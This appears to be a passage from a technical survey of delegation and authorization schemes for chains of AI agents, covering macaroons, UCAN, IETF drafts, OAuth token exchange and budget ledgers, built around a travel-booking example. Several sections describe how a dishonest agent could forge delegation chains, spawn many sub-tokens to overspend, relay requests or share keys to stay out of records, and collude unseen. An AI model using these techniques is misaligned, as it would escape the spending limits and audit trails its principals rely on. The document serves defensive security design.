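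The flight agent could also use its copy of DT0 to write a new token numbered 1, with the hash of DT0 as its parent hash and a maximum price of $400, and bind it to the fare checker's key. The price is within the planner's $500 limit, but the airline should still reject the token because the flight agent signed it, while DT0 belongs to the planner. UCAN requires this check when it matches each audience to the next issuer. Asor's eight steps require a valid signature on every token, but none requires a child's signature to come from the key bound to its parent. Read literally, they would accept this token. Asor's published test cases include a token moved to a different parent, but the draft doesn't mention one in which the wrong agent signs a new token. The missing check is easy to add, but an implementation that followed only the written steps could not be sure who had delegated to whom.

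The depth rule has a smaller gap. The third step compares the chain's length only with the maximum depth in DT0, so if the planner set a lower maximum in DT1 to stop the flight agent from delegating, that limit would have no effect.

Macaroons are hard to use across companies because there is no common language for restrictions. Asor's proposal partly addresses this by defining six types of limit: a maximum, a minimum, a list of allowed values, a list of forbidden values, a required prefix, and a rank on an ordered scale. A verifier that doesn't recognise a type must refuse the request. Any verifier that supports these types can determine that a maximum of 300 is stricter than one of 500, whatever the number measures. Companies would still have to agree on what "price" includes and what "flight.search" permits.

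### Old tokens and unlimited children

Asor acknowledges that making a narrower token doesn't invalidate its parent, as with macaroons. Signed chains add a risk, because the fare checker receives copies of DT0 and DT1 along with its own token. If those were bearer tokens, the fare checker could use the planner's token to spend Alice's money.

This question came up on the OAuth working group's mailing list in June 2026, in a discussion of Niyikiza's proposed tokens. The tokens list the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may pass to them. According to the Niyikiza draft's abstract, a holder with permission to delegate can derive a token with equal or narrower permissions offline, and any service with the root issuer's key can check the chain offline. Someone signing as Neil pointed out that the parent tokens remain valid and asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from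 sending one of them back to an agent higher up. As far as Neil could tell, only the last token required proof of a key. Asor's draft binds every token to its holder's key, so the fare checker can't use DT0 without the planner's private key.

Asor also recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for tokens at the end of a chain. A service with an outdated revocation list may accept a revoked token, and a short lifetime limits how long it can do so. But a long task then needs a steady supply of new tokens, so the agents that issue them have to remain available.

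The token format doesn't limit how many children a token can have. The planner could create a thousand children of DT0, each allowing purchases of up to $300, and every one could pass the eight steps. The algorithm has no side effects, so it doesn't keep a running total. Asor leaves any limit on the number of children to "the issuing infrastructure". But in offline delegation, that infrastructure is the delegating agent's own software, which may be the program that needs limiting.

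An agent's fan-out can be limited from outside only if another party takes part when the agent delegates. In *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a parent agent asks a protected program called a kernel for a child credential. The kernel checks the permissions and the depth, a registry issues the credential, and the system records the link between parent and child. The system could therefore count children that never make a request, but agents can no longer delegate offline. The paper sets out a design and leaves performance tests to later work.

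### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, has working code in Python and Rust. It uses a signed JWT for a single hop and a Biscuit for longer chains. The first block of a chain contains the principal's identity, the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum depth, which is three by default. Each delegating agent adds a block that identifies it and the recipient, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for delegating. When the work is done, the last agent can add a block with the cost and a hash of the result. Both are the agent's own claims unless somebody else checks and signs them.

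The budget is a ceiling for each token, so other software has to track the total. AIP relies on tokens that last less than an hour and has no working revocation system.

Prakash writes that each agent signs its block with its own key. Ordinary Biscuit blocks aren't signed that way, and the paper doesn't mention Biscuit's third-party blocks, which are. If an implementation used only ordinary blocks, an agent could write another agent's name in its block, much as a dishonest agent can with a macaroon.

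Prakash timed the code on an Apple M3 Max laptop, with 100 runs for each length of chain:

| Delegation blocks | Size in bytes, Python | Size in bytes, Rust | Verification in ms, Python | Verification in ms, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 | 520 | 0.110 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 832 | 940 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| 2 | 1,172 | 1,316 | 0.248 | 0.403 |
| 3 | 1,512 | 1,696 | 0.315 | 0.516 |
| 4 | 1,856 | 2,072 | 0.379 | 0.625 |
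| 5 | 2,196 | 2,448 | 0.447 | 0.745 |

The fare checker's chain would have two delegation blocks, so it would be a little over a kilobyte long and take less than half a millisecond to check. Even the longest chain fits easily in the header of a web request, which Prakash says is limited to 8 KB. In ten runs with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, extending and checking the tokens took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749 for the whole task, so the cryptography itself is clearly fast enough for agents. However, the tests ran on one machine, so they exclude delays between companies. These can matter even for an offline token, because a verifier that hasn't saved the root's public key has to fetch it from the root's website.

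The attack tests are less informative. Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each: using a tool outside the delegated scope, delegating beyond the maximum depth, sending an expired token, checking a token against the wrong key, leaving the reason blank, and altering the token. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary JWTs stopped four of the six attacks, and unsigned requests stopped none. Repeating an attack on code that behaves the same way every time adds little evidence. The two attacks that ordinary JWTs missed broke rules that AIP introduces, the depth limit and the required reason, and an agent can satisfy the second rule by writing anything in the reason field. Prakash acknowledges that a thief could use a stolen token until it expires, and that agents could collude within the permissions they have.

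### Which drafts have been adopted

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft and address it to an IETF working group without the group having adopted it. The names of adopted drafts normally begin with "draft-ietf-". Asor's draft is addressed to WIMSE, a group that works on identity for software, but its name begins with "draft-asor-". Both it and Niyikiza's draft are individual submissions. Asor's expires on 7 March 2027 and Niyikiza's on 17 December 2026.

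Two other individual drafts are similar. The *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026) signs each link in the chain and ties it to its parent. It argues that a service that checks only the end of a chain is really making a single trust decision. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose a verifiable record of each delegation inside an OAuth token. They work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta. They addressed the draft to the OAuth working group, but the "draft-liu-" prefix in its name marks it as an individual submission. The March version expired in September.

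The OAuth working group has adopted two drafts that Asor cites. One defines the lists that services use to look up revoked tokens. The other helps carry identity and authorization from one organisation's systems to another's, but Asor notes that it doesn't enforce narrowing along a chain. So the IETF has adopted some related mechanisms, but not the offline agent chains described here. Asor hopes to merge the proposal with Niyikiza's, so the details of both may change.

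### What the verifier sees

When the fare checker makes a request, the airline receives one complete delegation path, from the first signature to the key behind the request. The airline can save this path for an auditor with the public keys to check later. Publishing Alice's UCAN delegations, or tokens in Asor's format, would not let readers use them, because each works only with its recipient's private key. A published Biscuit, like a published macaroon, would normally work for anyone until it expired. UCAN and Asor's format therefore remove one obstacle to logging sub-delegations: a monitor could check each entry without gaining any authority from it.

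But the airline learns of the path only when the fare checker uses it. The flight agent could have signed D3 that morning or a second before the request, and the signature alone doesn't show which. The path also leaves out the hotel agent and any other agents the planner delegated to. If the fare checker has a second valid path, it can choose which one to send. And the path connects only keys, so it doesn't show a helper that writes requests for the flight agent to sign.

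## OAuth token exchange: passing authority on through a server

In OAuth token exchange, an agent that needs a token for delegated work has to ask a server for it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), which engineers usually call RFC 8693, sets out the procedure. Unlike the agent drafts, it is a finished IETF standard. Agents can't use it to re-delegate offline, as they can with macaroons and UCAN, because a server has to issue each new token.

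### One exchange, step by step

The request contains a subject token, which represents the person the agent acts for, and usually an actor token, which identifies the agent that will use the new token. It can also name the services and permissions the new token should cover. The authorization server validates the tokens, applies its own policy, and returns a new token or an error.

Suppose that Alice's travel company runs the authorization server, and that the planner already has a token naming Alice as the subject and the planner as the actor. The planner calls the flight agent and sends this token along. The flight agent presents it to the server as the subject token, adds an actor token that proves its own identity, and asks for permission to search for and buy flights. Later the fare checker does the same with the flight agent's token, but asks only to search. In simplified form, the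 fare checker's new token contains:

```
{
  "iss":   "travel company",
  "sub":   "Alice",
  "aud":   "airline",
  "scope": "flight.search",
  "exp":   "12 June, 14:00",
  "act": {
    "sub": "fare checker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "flight agent",
      "act": { "sub": "planner" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" (for "actor") names the agent that is using the token now. Each earlier agent is one level further in.

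Much of this is optional. If the flight agent sent no actor token, the new token would identify only Alice, and the airline couldn't tell the agent from her. Jones calls this impersonation. Even when there is an actor token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names the agent. The standard also suggests restricting the new token's scope and lifetime, but the server doesn't have to do so.

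The old token still works after an exchange, and revoking it doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. If the travel company revokes the planner's token at noon, the fare checker's may keep working until 14:00. A server that kept a record of its exchanges could find the later tokens and revoke them too, but the standard leaves this to each implementation. With macaroons, blacklisting the nonce would invalidate the original and every macaroon derived from it.

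### Why earlier agents are "informational only"

When the airline decides whether to allow a search, the standard lets it consider only the top-level claims and the current actor, here the fare checker. The names nested further in are "informational only", so the airline may not refuse the search because it distrusts the planner.

The rule makes sense because the server checked the fare checker's identity during the exchange but copied the other two names from the flight agent's token. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that a server doesn't authenticate earlier actors merely by repeating them in a new token. If the old token came from another organisation, the server is trusting that organisation to have identified them correctly. The number of names isn't a reliable count of the hops either, since the standard has no rule for merging repeated names and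 an agent that exchanges its own token twice may appear twice.

### Which server has a record of each hop

If all the agents use the travel company's server, the server receives a request for every handover, including the one to the hotel agent, even if the hotel agent never books anything. The company could therefore record the whole delegation tree, which it couldn't do with macaroons or offline signed chains.

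However, the standard covers only the request and the response, so the company has to decide to keep records. The agents also have to use the exchange. In the example, the flight agent receives the planner's token in order to exchange it. If that is a bearer token, the flight agent could skip the exchange and spend Alice's money directly, and the purchases would appear to be the planner's. Some OAuth proposals don't involve a server at each hop. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents extend signed chains offline, much like the agent drafts described earlier.

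When a task crosses from one organisation to another, the server that handles a hop need not be the original issuer. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to make the crossing. This is a working-group draft, and in August 2026 it was in the queue for publication as a proposed standard. Suppose that the airline has its own authorization server:

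1. The flight agent finds the address of the airline's authorization server.
2. It sends its token to the travel company's server and asks for one that the airline's server will accept.
3. The travel company's server returns a signed intermediate token addressed to the airline's server. In the draft's example, this lasts 60 seconds.
4. The flight agent presents the intermediate token to the airline's server.
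5. The airline's server checks the signature with the travel company's public key and issues an access token of its own.
6. The flight agent uses the access token at the airline.

If the flight agent then calls on the fare checker, the fare checker can exchange the airline's token at the airline's server. The travel company issued the original token but plays no part in this last hop. If both companies keep records, they would contain:

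| Event | Travel company's server | Airline's server |
|---|---|---|
| Alice delegates to the planner | Yes | Only if the intermediate token mentions it |
| The planner delegates to the flight agent | Yes | Only if the intermediate token mentions it |
| The planner delegates to the hotel agent | Yes | No |
| The flight agent asks for access to the airline | Yes | Yes |
| The flight agent delegates to the fare checker | No | Yes |

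Neither server has the whole tree. To reconstruct it, somebody would need both companies' records and a way to match them. Matching can be difficult because servers may add, change or remove claims when passing them from one organisation to another. In one of the draft's examples, a bank tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but leaves out that the customer has a premium account. The same user can also have different usernames, such as "johndoe" at one organisation and "doe.john" at the other.

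Neither record would show one agent giving another a copy of a bearer token, because no server takes part. The servers also have no signed statement from the planner that it chose the flight agent.

The travel company also may not know how many access tokens the airline's server issues, because an agent can reuse the same intermediate token unless the server forbids it. The draft does recommend that the airline's server not issue refresh tokens, which would let the flight agent keep renewing its access. Without them, the flight agent has to return to the travel company once the intermediate token expires, and the company can refuse if Alice has cancelled the trip.

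### False chains

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an analysis sent to the OAuth working group in February 2026, describes a way to get a server to sign a delegation history that never happened. The server validates the subject token and the actor token separately, and the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same delegation. A dishonest agent working for Alice could combine her token with the identity token of an agent that works only for Bob. The server would then issue a token in which Alice's agent appears to have delegated to Bob's. The signature is genuine, so the airline has no reason to reject the token.

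Misplacing an agent in the history matters even if earlier actors are only informational. According to the analysis, companies will use the names anyway, for example in audits or to check whether a human was involved. That seems right, and an audit that blames the wrong agent does harm even if the airline ignored the history. In the analysis's own examples, the misplaced agent is also the current actor, which services are supposed to take into account.

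However, the dishonest agent already has a token for Alice's account. It gains something only if Bob's agent has access that it lacks, or if it wants Bob's agent to take the blame. If Bob's agent cooperates, the chain is arguably accurate, since it describes an unauthorised delegation that took place. The analysis is based on the text of the standard and includes no test against a running server.

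To prevent this, the server should check that the new actor is the one the current actor meant to delegate to. The standard has a field for this, "may_act", which lists who may act for the subject. If the planner's token listed only the flight agent and the hotel agent, the server could reject Bob's agent. But the issuer would have to know the planner's helpers in advance, and agents often choose helpers as they go. The field also doesn't help if the flight agent itself is compromised. Another suggestion in the analysis is for the server to compare each chain with its own record of delegations. This should work well within one company, but less well between companies that each have only part of the record.

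### The 2026 repairs

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, want tokens to show more than the agents' names. They list three gaps in the existing scheme: "act" omits the limits set at each hop, it contains no confirmation from the delegating agent, and there is no way to pause and ask the user. Their draft adds a claim called "delegation_chain", with one record for each handover between agents, newest first. The fare checker's token could include:

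```
                    record 0           record 1
from                flight agent       planner
to                  fare checker       flight agent
time                12 June, 10:07     12 June, 10:05
scope               flight.search      flight.search flight.buy
agent's signature   flight agent's     planner's
server's signature  travel company's   travel company's
```

Alice's own grant to the planner has no record here, but the records can refer to it.

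Here the delegating agent, the planner, asks the server for a token for the flight agent, so it doesn't have to hand over its own. The server checks that the new token's scope is no broader than the planner's and that the flight agent is genuine. It can also hold the request until Alice approves it. The draft recommends this for an agent that is new to her, for risky operations such as payments, and for delegations to another organisation, though she can give standing approval in advance.

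The most useful fields in the record are optional. A minimal record contains only the two names, the time, a short summary and the server's signature. The airline is supposed to check that the scope never widens along the chain, but it can't do this with minimal records because it receives only the last token. The agent's signature is recommended but not required. It would stop a dishonest server from making up a delegation unless the server also had the agent's key, and it would leave signed evidence if an agent did delegate to Bob's agent.

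The draft's rule for checking that the records join up has two fields swapped, so the draft's own two-hop example would fail it. Applied to the example here, the rule would require the planner, which delegates in record 1, to be the same agent as the fare checker, which receives the delegation in record 0.

The draft is also unclear about how records are verified between organisations. In one passage, the airline checks each record with the key of the server that issued it. In another, the receiving server re-signs the earlier records, so the airline has to trust that server about them. The agents' signatures would remain valid after re-signing as long as the other fields stayed the same.

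Liu and colleagues estimate that each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes. A chain of five hops, the maximum they recommend, could therefore take up 5 KB of the usual 8 KB limit on headers. The server could store the chain and put only a reference in the token, but the airline would then need another round trip to read the chain. The draft is an individual submission and is due to expire on 8 December 2026.

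McGuinness's less ambitious actor profile identifies each agent by its name and the organisation that assigned that name, since two companies might both have an agent called "flight-agent". It can also label the agent's type, such as "ai_agent". This makes chains from different companies easier to read, but doesn't make the earlier names any more trustworthy.

A companion draft, McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (2026), deals with that problem. Each server that adds an agent to the chain signs a receipt that records the user, the agent, the time and a hash of the previous receipt. Later servers must pass old receipts on unchanged. The airline can then check the travel company's receipts with the travel company's key, so a dishonest server in between can't invent the earlier hops.

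A token may have receipts for only the most recent hops, which lets companies adopt the scheme gradually. A separate flag marks tokens in which every named agent has a receipt. Even a complete set covers only a single chain, so the hotel agent wouldn't appear in the fare checker's token. Receipts don't prove what permissions an agent had at the time, and McGuinness leaves public logs out of the design. A server that had accepted mismatched tokens would also sign a receipt for the false hop. Receipts therefore don't replace the checks in the exchange or the agents' signatures that Liu and colleagues recommend.

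Both of McGuinness's drafts date from April 2026 and were due to expire around the end of October unless renewed. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), another April draft, defines six formats for actor chains, with partial disclosure as an option.

### A server at every hop on purpose

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), like Niyikiza's offline tokens, aims to ensure that authority only narrows. But Sweeney gives up offline delegation to make revocation fast. Alice would store her airline credentials in a vault on a Delegation Server. The planner would receive a token that works only at that server. To buy a ticket, the planner would send the server the token, proof of its key and the details of the purchase. The server would check them, call the airline with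 Alice's real credentials, and return only the airline's reply.

The planner also has to ask this server for a token for the flight agent. The new permissions must be a strict subset of the planner's, so an agent can't pass on everything it has. The server signs a receipt that identifies the old token, the new token, both agents and the narrowed permissions. This ties each hop to the one before it and is meant to prevent false chains.

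If Alice revokes a token, the server must reject it within one second and all its descendants within five. Because requests go through the server, revocation works even if the airline's own systems don't support delegation. The draft requires these times but gives no measurements. It is an individual submission that expires in January 2027.

The design moves the risk of credential theft to the vault, although Sweeney says it eliminates such theft because an agent has nothing to steal. A vault that held the credentials of thousands of people would be an attractive target. The records may also be of limited use for identifying agents, because the server must accept unfamiliar keys and agents are supposed to make a new key for every session. Unless the server accepts only agents or operators that Alice has approved beforehand, it could have a complete record of a chain of keys that nobody recognises.

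*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a similar system for US government agencies, with a working prototype. An agent that wants to delegate sends its request to a central Delegation Authority Service. The service checks that the recipient is registered, that the permissions don't widen, that the agencies' policies still apply and that the parent token hasn't expired. It also uses a small language-analysis model to judge whether the sub-task fits the user's original goal. It then issues a token containing the hash of its parent. Since the service keeps every token, it can trace any action back to the user by following the hashes.

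The service keeps checking after it issues a token. A proxy compares each call with a list of permitted operations, and a filter checks whether the result is a permitted type. In Patil's example, an agent handling disability benefits may read records but not send them outside the agency. If it uses a permitted query to produce a demographic profile, the filter blocks the result.

Patil tested the prototype on 516 scenarios, 150 of them attacks and 366 legitimate. It stopped all the attacks and blocked nothing legitimate. The list of permitted operations accounted for 130 of the stopped attacks, and the output filter caught the other 20. The check on the agent's intentions therefore didn't add to the total, although it stopped some attacks earlier. That check caught only 3 of 23 attacks reworded to sound harmless. In a separate 28-step test with requests written by a language model, the service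 blocked the 5 attacks and allowed the other 23 steps.

Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and built each category of attack so that one of the checks could catch it. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the checks work as intended, but weak evidence about attackers who look for gaps in them. Patil also ran a model checker over about 2.7 million states of the design and found no violation of its fixed rules. The model checking didn't cover the code or the judgement of intentions.

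### What complete records cost

SentinelAgent adds about 20 milliseconds to each step, including 15 for the check on intentions. Issuing a token takes 8.9 milliseconds, while the proxy and the output filter take less than half a millisecond each. Patil estimates that 10,000 steps an hour would need 56 processor-hours a day, but at 20 milliseconds a step the total is about 1.3. The tests ran on a Mac with 18 GB of memory, so they are of little use for estimating delays between distant organisations. Still, as in the macaroon tests, a round trip at each handover is short compared with the time a language model takes to respond. The proxy and the filter handle every request, but at the measured speeds they would add less than half a second in total to 500 consecutive fare searches, plus any extra network delay.

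Outages are a bigger problem under Sweeney's design. With ordinary token exchange, agents can't make new delegations while the server is down, but they can usually keep using the tokens they have. In Sweeney's design, agents can't do anything at the airline during an outage, because the Delegation Server has the credentials.

Patil simulated three copies of the signing service, any two of which could approve a token. The system kept working when one copy crashed or produced bad signatures, and correctly stopped when two crashed. If the whole service is unreachable, Patil suggests letting agents continue for a limited time on saved permissions and auditing their actions afterwards. The record would then be incomplete when an agent acts.

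Even with a server at every hop, the record may be incomplete, because agents can influence one another without a formal delegation. If the fare checker asks an outside agent which flights to look up and then runs the searches itself, the server records only the fare checker. Patil lists collusion through side channels as an unsolved problem.

For a company that already runs an authorization server for its own agents, these drawbacks seem acceptable, particularly when the agents spend money. They are harder to accept when the agents belong to several companies, which would all have to trust one operator with their requests and with the power to stop their work. Patil acknowledges that a compromise of the service would void all its guarantees. As with macaroons, outsiders can't safely be allowed to check the prototype's tokens, because it signs them with keyed hashes. The hashes that link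 the tokens would expose a change to a single entry, but the operator has both the signing key and the only complete copy of the chain, so it could rewrite the whole chain.

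## What a log of first grants shows and what it misses

For Alice's trip, a first-grant log contains one entry, her grant to the planner. If every verifier enforces attenuation, that grant limits what any single request in the delegation tree can do, even one from an agent Alice has never heard of. But the log doesn't show which agents are in the tree, and the grant alone doesn't limit their total spending.

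### The limit on a single request

We can see why the limit holds by treating a grant as the set of requests it permits. A request includes everything a verifier can check, such as the action, the service, the amount and the time. Alice's grant contains "buy a seat for $280 at 15:00 on 12 June" but not "buy a seat for $600".

In any chain of n grants in the tree, A(1) is Alice's grant, A(2) is the planner's grant to the next agent, and so on down to A(n).

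```
Rule:        A(k+1) ⊆ A(k)      each grant is a subset of its parent
Claim:       A(n) ⊆ A(1)        the last grant is a subset of Alice's

One grant:   A(1) ⊆ A(1)
One more:    if A(k) ⊆ A(1), then A(k+1) ⊆ A(k) ⊆ A(1)
```

The verifier accepts only requests in A(n), all of which are also in A(1). *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives the same proof for skills, which are add-on modules that agents use and that can call one another. Since a request includes its time, the log also shows the time by which all authority in the tree must end. If Alice's grant expires at 23:00, everything derived from it must expire by then too.

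Macaroons and UCAN reach the same result without comparing grants, because every request must meet both Alice's conditions and the later ones.

The proof depends on several assumptions, the most obvious being that verifiers really do the checking. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a prototype in which four parties handle healthcare reimbursements. The prototype rejected 14 of the 15 kinds of attack it was tested against. The remaining test showed that it authenticated requests at each hop but never checked whether the delegated authority had narrowed. In *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, the verifier repeats a check that the signer should already have made, so it still rejects an overly broad grant that a buggy signer has approved. In Patil's system, where only the central service can sign tokens, the limit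 depends on that service making every comparison correctly.

The chain must also start with Alice's grant. In a separate experiment by Donno and colleagues, an intermediary had the shared key that protected the record of authority, so it could change the record and produce a valid keyed hash for the new version. A verifier that compared the chain with the logged grant would detect an altered record that exceeded Alice's limits, but only if the log entry gave those limits in full.

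Software also needs rules for comparing permissions, like those in Asor's draft. In an example from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), it has to determine that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records".

Finally, the logged grant has to cover everything the agents pass on under it. *L3M* (2026), which proves properties of a system for running trees of agents, found that a child's access could exceed its parent's stored grant. The child could also receive access to the parent's own refs (pointers to versions of its files), which the grant didn't list. The paper therefore proves a looser limit that includes those refs. Similarly, if the planner has its own airline account, it can let the flight agent use that account, and Alice's grant doesn't restrict what the flight agent does there.

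An agent may also work for several people. Surapani and colleagues note that delegations can merge as well as branch, so the hotel agent could have one grant that starts with Alice and another that starts with Bob. Alice's log entry limits only what the agent does with her authority. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) allows for this by proving that all the effects of the actions its system admits fall within the combined scope of the first grants. The result limits the kinds of thing agents can do, but not how often they do them.

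### What the entry leaves out

Very different trees can produce the same log entry. The planner could be doing all the work itself, or it could have delegated to a thousand agents, some nine hops away. Even if the tree were limited to three hops and each agent could delegate to at most ten others, 111 agents could have some of Alice's authority.

Alice therefore can't use the log to spot an unwanted recipient. Suppose she has had a dispute with the company that runs the fare checker and doesn't want it to know her travel plans. A monitor that searches the log for her name will find only the grant to the planner. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) argues that when organisations share data, the owner should have a say in whether a recipient can pass the data to a sub-agent. In its design, the owner sets a ceiling on what sub-agents may do, and a server checks every action. With Macaroons and UCAN,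 the holder decides whether to pass access on.

Revoking a single branch is also difficult. If somebody steals the fare checker's key, Alice would like to cut off that agent without stopping the hotel agent. The log identifies only her grant to the planner, and revoking that would stop both. Even if the flight agent tells her which grant to revoke, she can't tell how many other grants the same key has received. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes restricting only the affected branch after a security problem, but it assumes a trustworthy record of which agent delegated to which, and a first-grant log doesn't provide one.

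When something goes wrong, the log identifies the planner, whether the mistake was made by the planner or by an agent several hops away. This may be enough for Alice if the planner's operator agrees to be responsible for any agents the planner brings in, as a building contractor is for its subcontractors. But the operator would then need to find out who was at fault, and it may know only about the grants that its own agent made.

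*AI Identity* (2026) argues that an agent three hops down a chain can cause harm that nobody can trace to a responsible person. It cites a survey by the company Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communications between their agents. The argument seems too strong when the airline has saved a signed chain, since that at least identifies the keys involved. But it fairly describes what somebody could learn from the first grant alone.

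The log's timestamp for Alice's grant doesn't help to date the later grants. Suppose an attacker takes over the flight agent at 11:00. An investigator would want to separate the grants the agent made before then, which are probably genuine, from the ones it made afterward, which are suspect. The investigator can't rely on the dates inside the tokens, because the attacker can backdate new ones.

The log also doesn't show whether any agent used the authority. If Alice disputes a hotel charge, her grant shows that the planner was allowed to book a room, but she needs the hotel's records to see whether it did. She also can't see from the log that the flight agent never bought anything, so she doesn't learn that she could safely grant less next time.

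### Ten agents with $500 each

The proof limits each request separately. Suppose the planner delegates to ten agents and gives each a token with the limit "at most $500". Every token obeys the subset rule, because $500 is no more than Alice allowed. If the airline keeps a separate total for each token, the ten agents can spend $5,000 between them without failing a check, and the planner can raise that amount by making more tokens offline. If the airline keeps no totals, a single agent can spend $500 repeatedly.

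*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents that each check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget. In its example, two agents share a budget of 10. Each sees that nothing has been spent and spends 6, for a total of 12. Neither made an error, and more checks between agents wouldn't help if none could see the total. The paper proposes either dividing the budget into fixed quotas or keeping a central ledger.

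Existing proposals often leave this problem to other software. In Prakash's protocol, the verifier checks only that the declared budget isn't negative. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorization for agents and identified limits on aggregates as one of two main unresolved gaps.

With quotas, the planner would give each of the ten agents $50. This keeps the total at $500, but no agent could buy a $280 ticket, even if the other nine had spent nothing. Some systems for running agents divide budgets automatically. In *L3M*, a parent lends part of its budget to a child, can't lend more than it has left, and gets the loan back when the child finishes.

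*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and uses the Rust programming language to prevent double spending within a program. When a parent hands part of its budget to a child, the compiler rejects any code in which the parent also tries to spend that part. But any code with access to the function that creates budgets can create a new one.

*Concordat* (2026) describes a software library that subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $500 could have given a child minus $100 and ended up with $600. The next version fixed this.

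These systems work because the agents run inside software that does the accounting. Offline tokens have no such software, so the airline can't tell whether a $50 token is one of ten or one of a thousand. Quotas therefore protect Alice only if she trusts the planner to divide the money properly, or if somebody else can see every token.

A counter tied to the first grant doesn't depend on the planner's honesty, because every purchase by any agent in the tree counts towards the same $500. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) similarly has sub-agents share their parent's budget, so creating more of them doesn't increase it. That budget refills over time, so it limits the rate of use, whereas Alice wants a fixed total.

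To use such a counter, the airline has to recognise tokens that come from the same first grant. Macaroons from the same grant share a nonce, UCAN requests refer to the hash of Alice's delegation, and token chains in Asor's format start with the original. OAuth tokens would need an added identifier, or the server would have to look up their origin in its records. The airline and the hotel also have to use the same counter, or the agents could spend $500 at each.

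### Reserving money before spending it

A shared counter can still fail if two agents read it at the same moment. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by reserving money before a payment. In its example, Jane, a finance director, lets a purchasing agent pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. With $5,000 left for the month, the agent proposes two $4,000 payments at the same time. If the system only looked up the balance, both could pass and the agent would spend $8,000. Instead, a ledger handles the requests one at a time. It reserves $4,000 for the first and refuses the second because only $1,000 is left.

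Jane's grant forbids the agent to delegate any further, so Alice's tree requires an extension. Each reservation has to count against her first grant, and not against the limit in the token of whichever agent is asking. A purchase would then work like this:

1. An agent proposes a $280 ticket. The system puts the details into a standard form and hashes them.
2. The system checks the proposal against the agent's permissions and the current rules.
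3. The ledger reserves $280 of Alice's $500, which leaves $220 for every other agent in the tree.
4. The system issues a credential that works once, expires within seconds or minutes, and is valid only for a payment with that hash.
5. The software that makes the payment recomputes the hash from the actual payment instruction. If the hashes match, it uses up the credential and submits the payment.
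6. The system records the result. If somebody cancels the payment, the ledger releases the $280.

If another agent requests $300 in the meantime, the third step fails. Even if all ten agents had tokens for $500, the total would still be $500. If the payment network doesn't reply after the fifth step, the software must check whether the payment went through before retrying, or it might pay twice.

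The protocol also keeps a permanent record of each grant, much like an entry in a first-grant log. Blackburn and colleagues stress that this record proves what somebody granted and when, but not that the grant is still valid. Jane might have lowered the limit since, so the system checks the current status before each payment.

Five executives of ChainIT, the company behind the protocol, wrote the paper, which describes a design but reports no performance measurements. Atomic reservation is a sound way to protect a limit, provided that every payment goes through the ledger. The main drawback is that agents can't buy anything while the ledger is unreachable. This seems minor, because they can still delegate offline and payments usually require a connection anyway. It would matter more for limits on frequent, small actions, such as reading customer records, because each action would need its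 own entry in the ledger. A faulty agent could also reserve the whole $500 and buy nothing, and the others would have to wait for the reservation to expire.

If the ledger records only amounts, Alice can see that $280 was spent, but not which agent spent it or how that agent got its authority.

### Who can see which grants

The table shows what each party can learn about the grants without asking the others. The delegating agent here is one in the middle of the tree, such as the flight agent.

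| Token | First-grant log | Issuer | Verifier | Delegating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Alice's grant | Caveats on macaroons it checks, usually without names | The same caveats and the issuer's answer | Caveats it received, and grants it made |
| Biscuit | Alice's grant | Nothing after the first grant | One chain at the time of use, usually without names | The chain above it, and grants it made |
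| UCAN or Asor's tokens | Alice's grant | Nothing after the first grant | One chain at the time of use, with a key for each hop | The chain above it, and grants it made |
| OAuth exchange at one server | Alice's grant | Every exchange, including for tokens nobody uses | The current agent, and earlier ones if the token lists them | Agents to which it gave its token |
| OAuth exchange across companies | Alice's grant | Exchanges at its own server | The current agent, and earlier ones if the token lists them | Agents to which it gave its token |
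| Copied bearer token | Alice's grant | Nothing about the copy | The original holder | Agents to which it gave a copy |

The issuer and the verifier can be the same party, as in the original macaroon design by Birgisson and colleagues. In UCAN, Alice herself issues the first grant, so there may be no company with a record of it.

The log's column is the same in every row because the type of token doesn't change what the log receives. With offline tokens, someone could reconstruct the tree by collecting every agent's records, but one dishonest or missing agent could leave a gap.

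### Relaying and shared credentials

Some ways of passing on authority don't create a grant, so even a complete record of grants wouldn't include them. For example, the flight agent could act as a proxy and relay the fare checker's searches under its own name. To the airline, these would look exactly like the flight agent's own searches.

The flight agent could also give the fare checker its credential, including the private key if the token is holder-bound. The fare checker could then act without the flight agent until the token expired. Because an agent is software, its operator can also run a second copy with the same key, and the airline can't tell the two apart.

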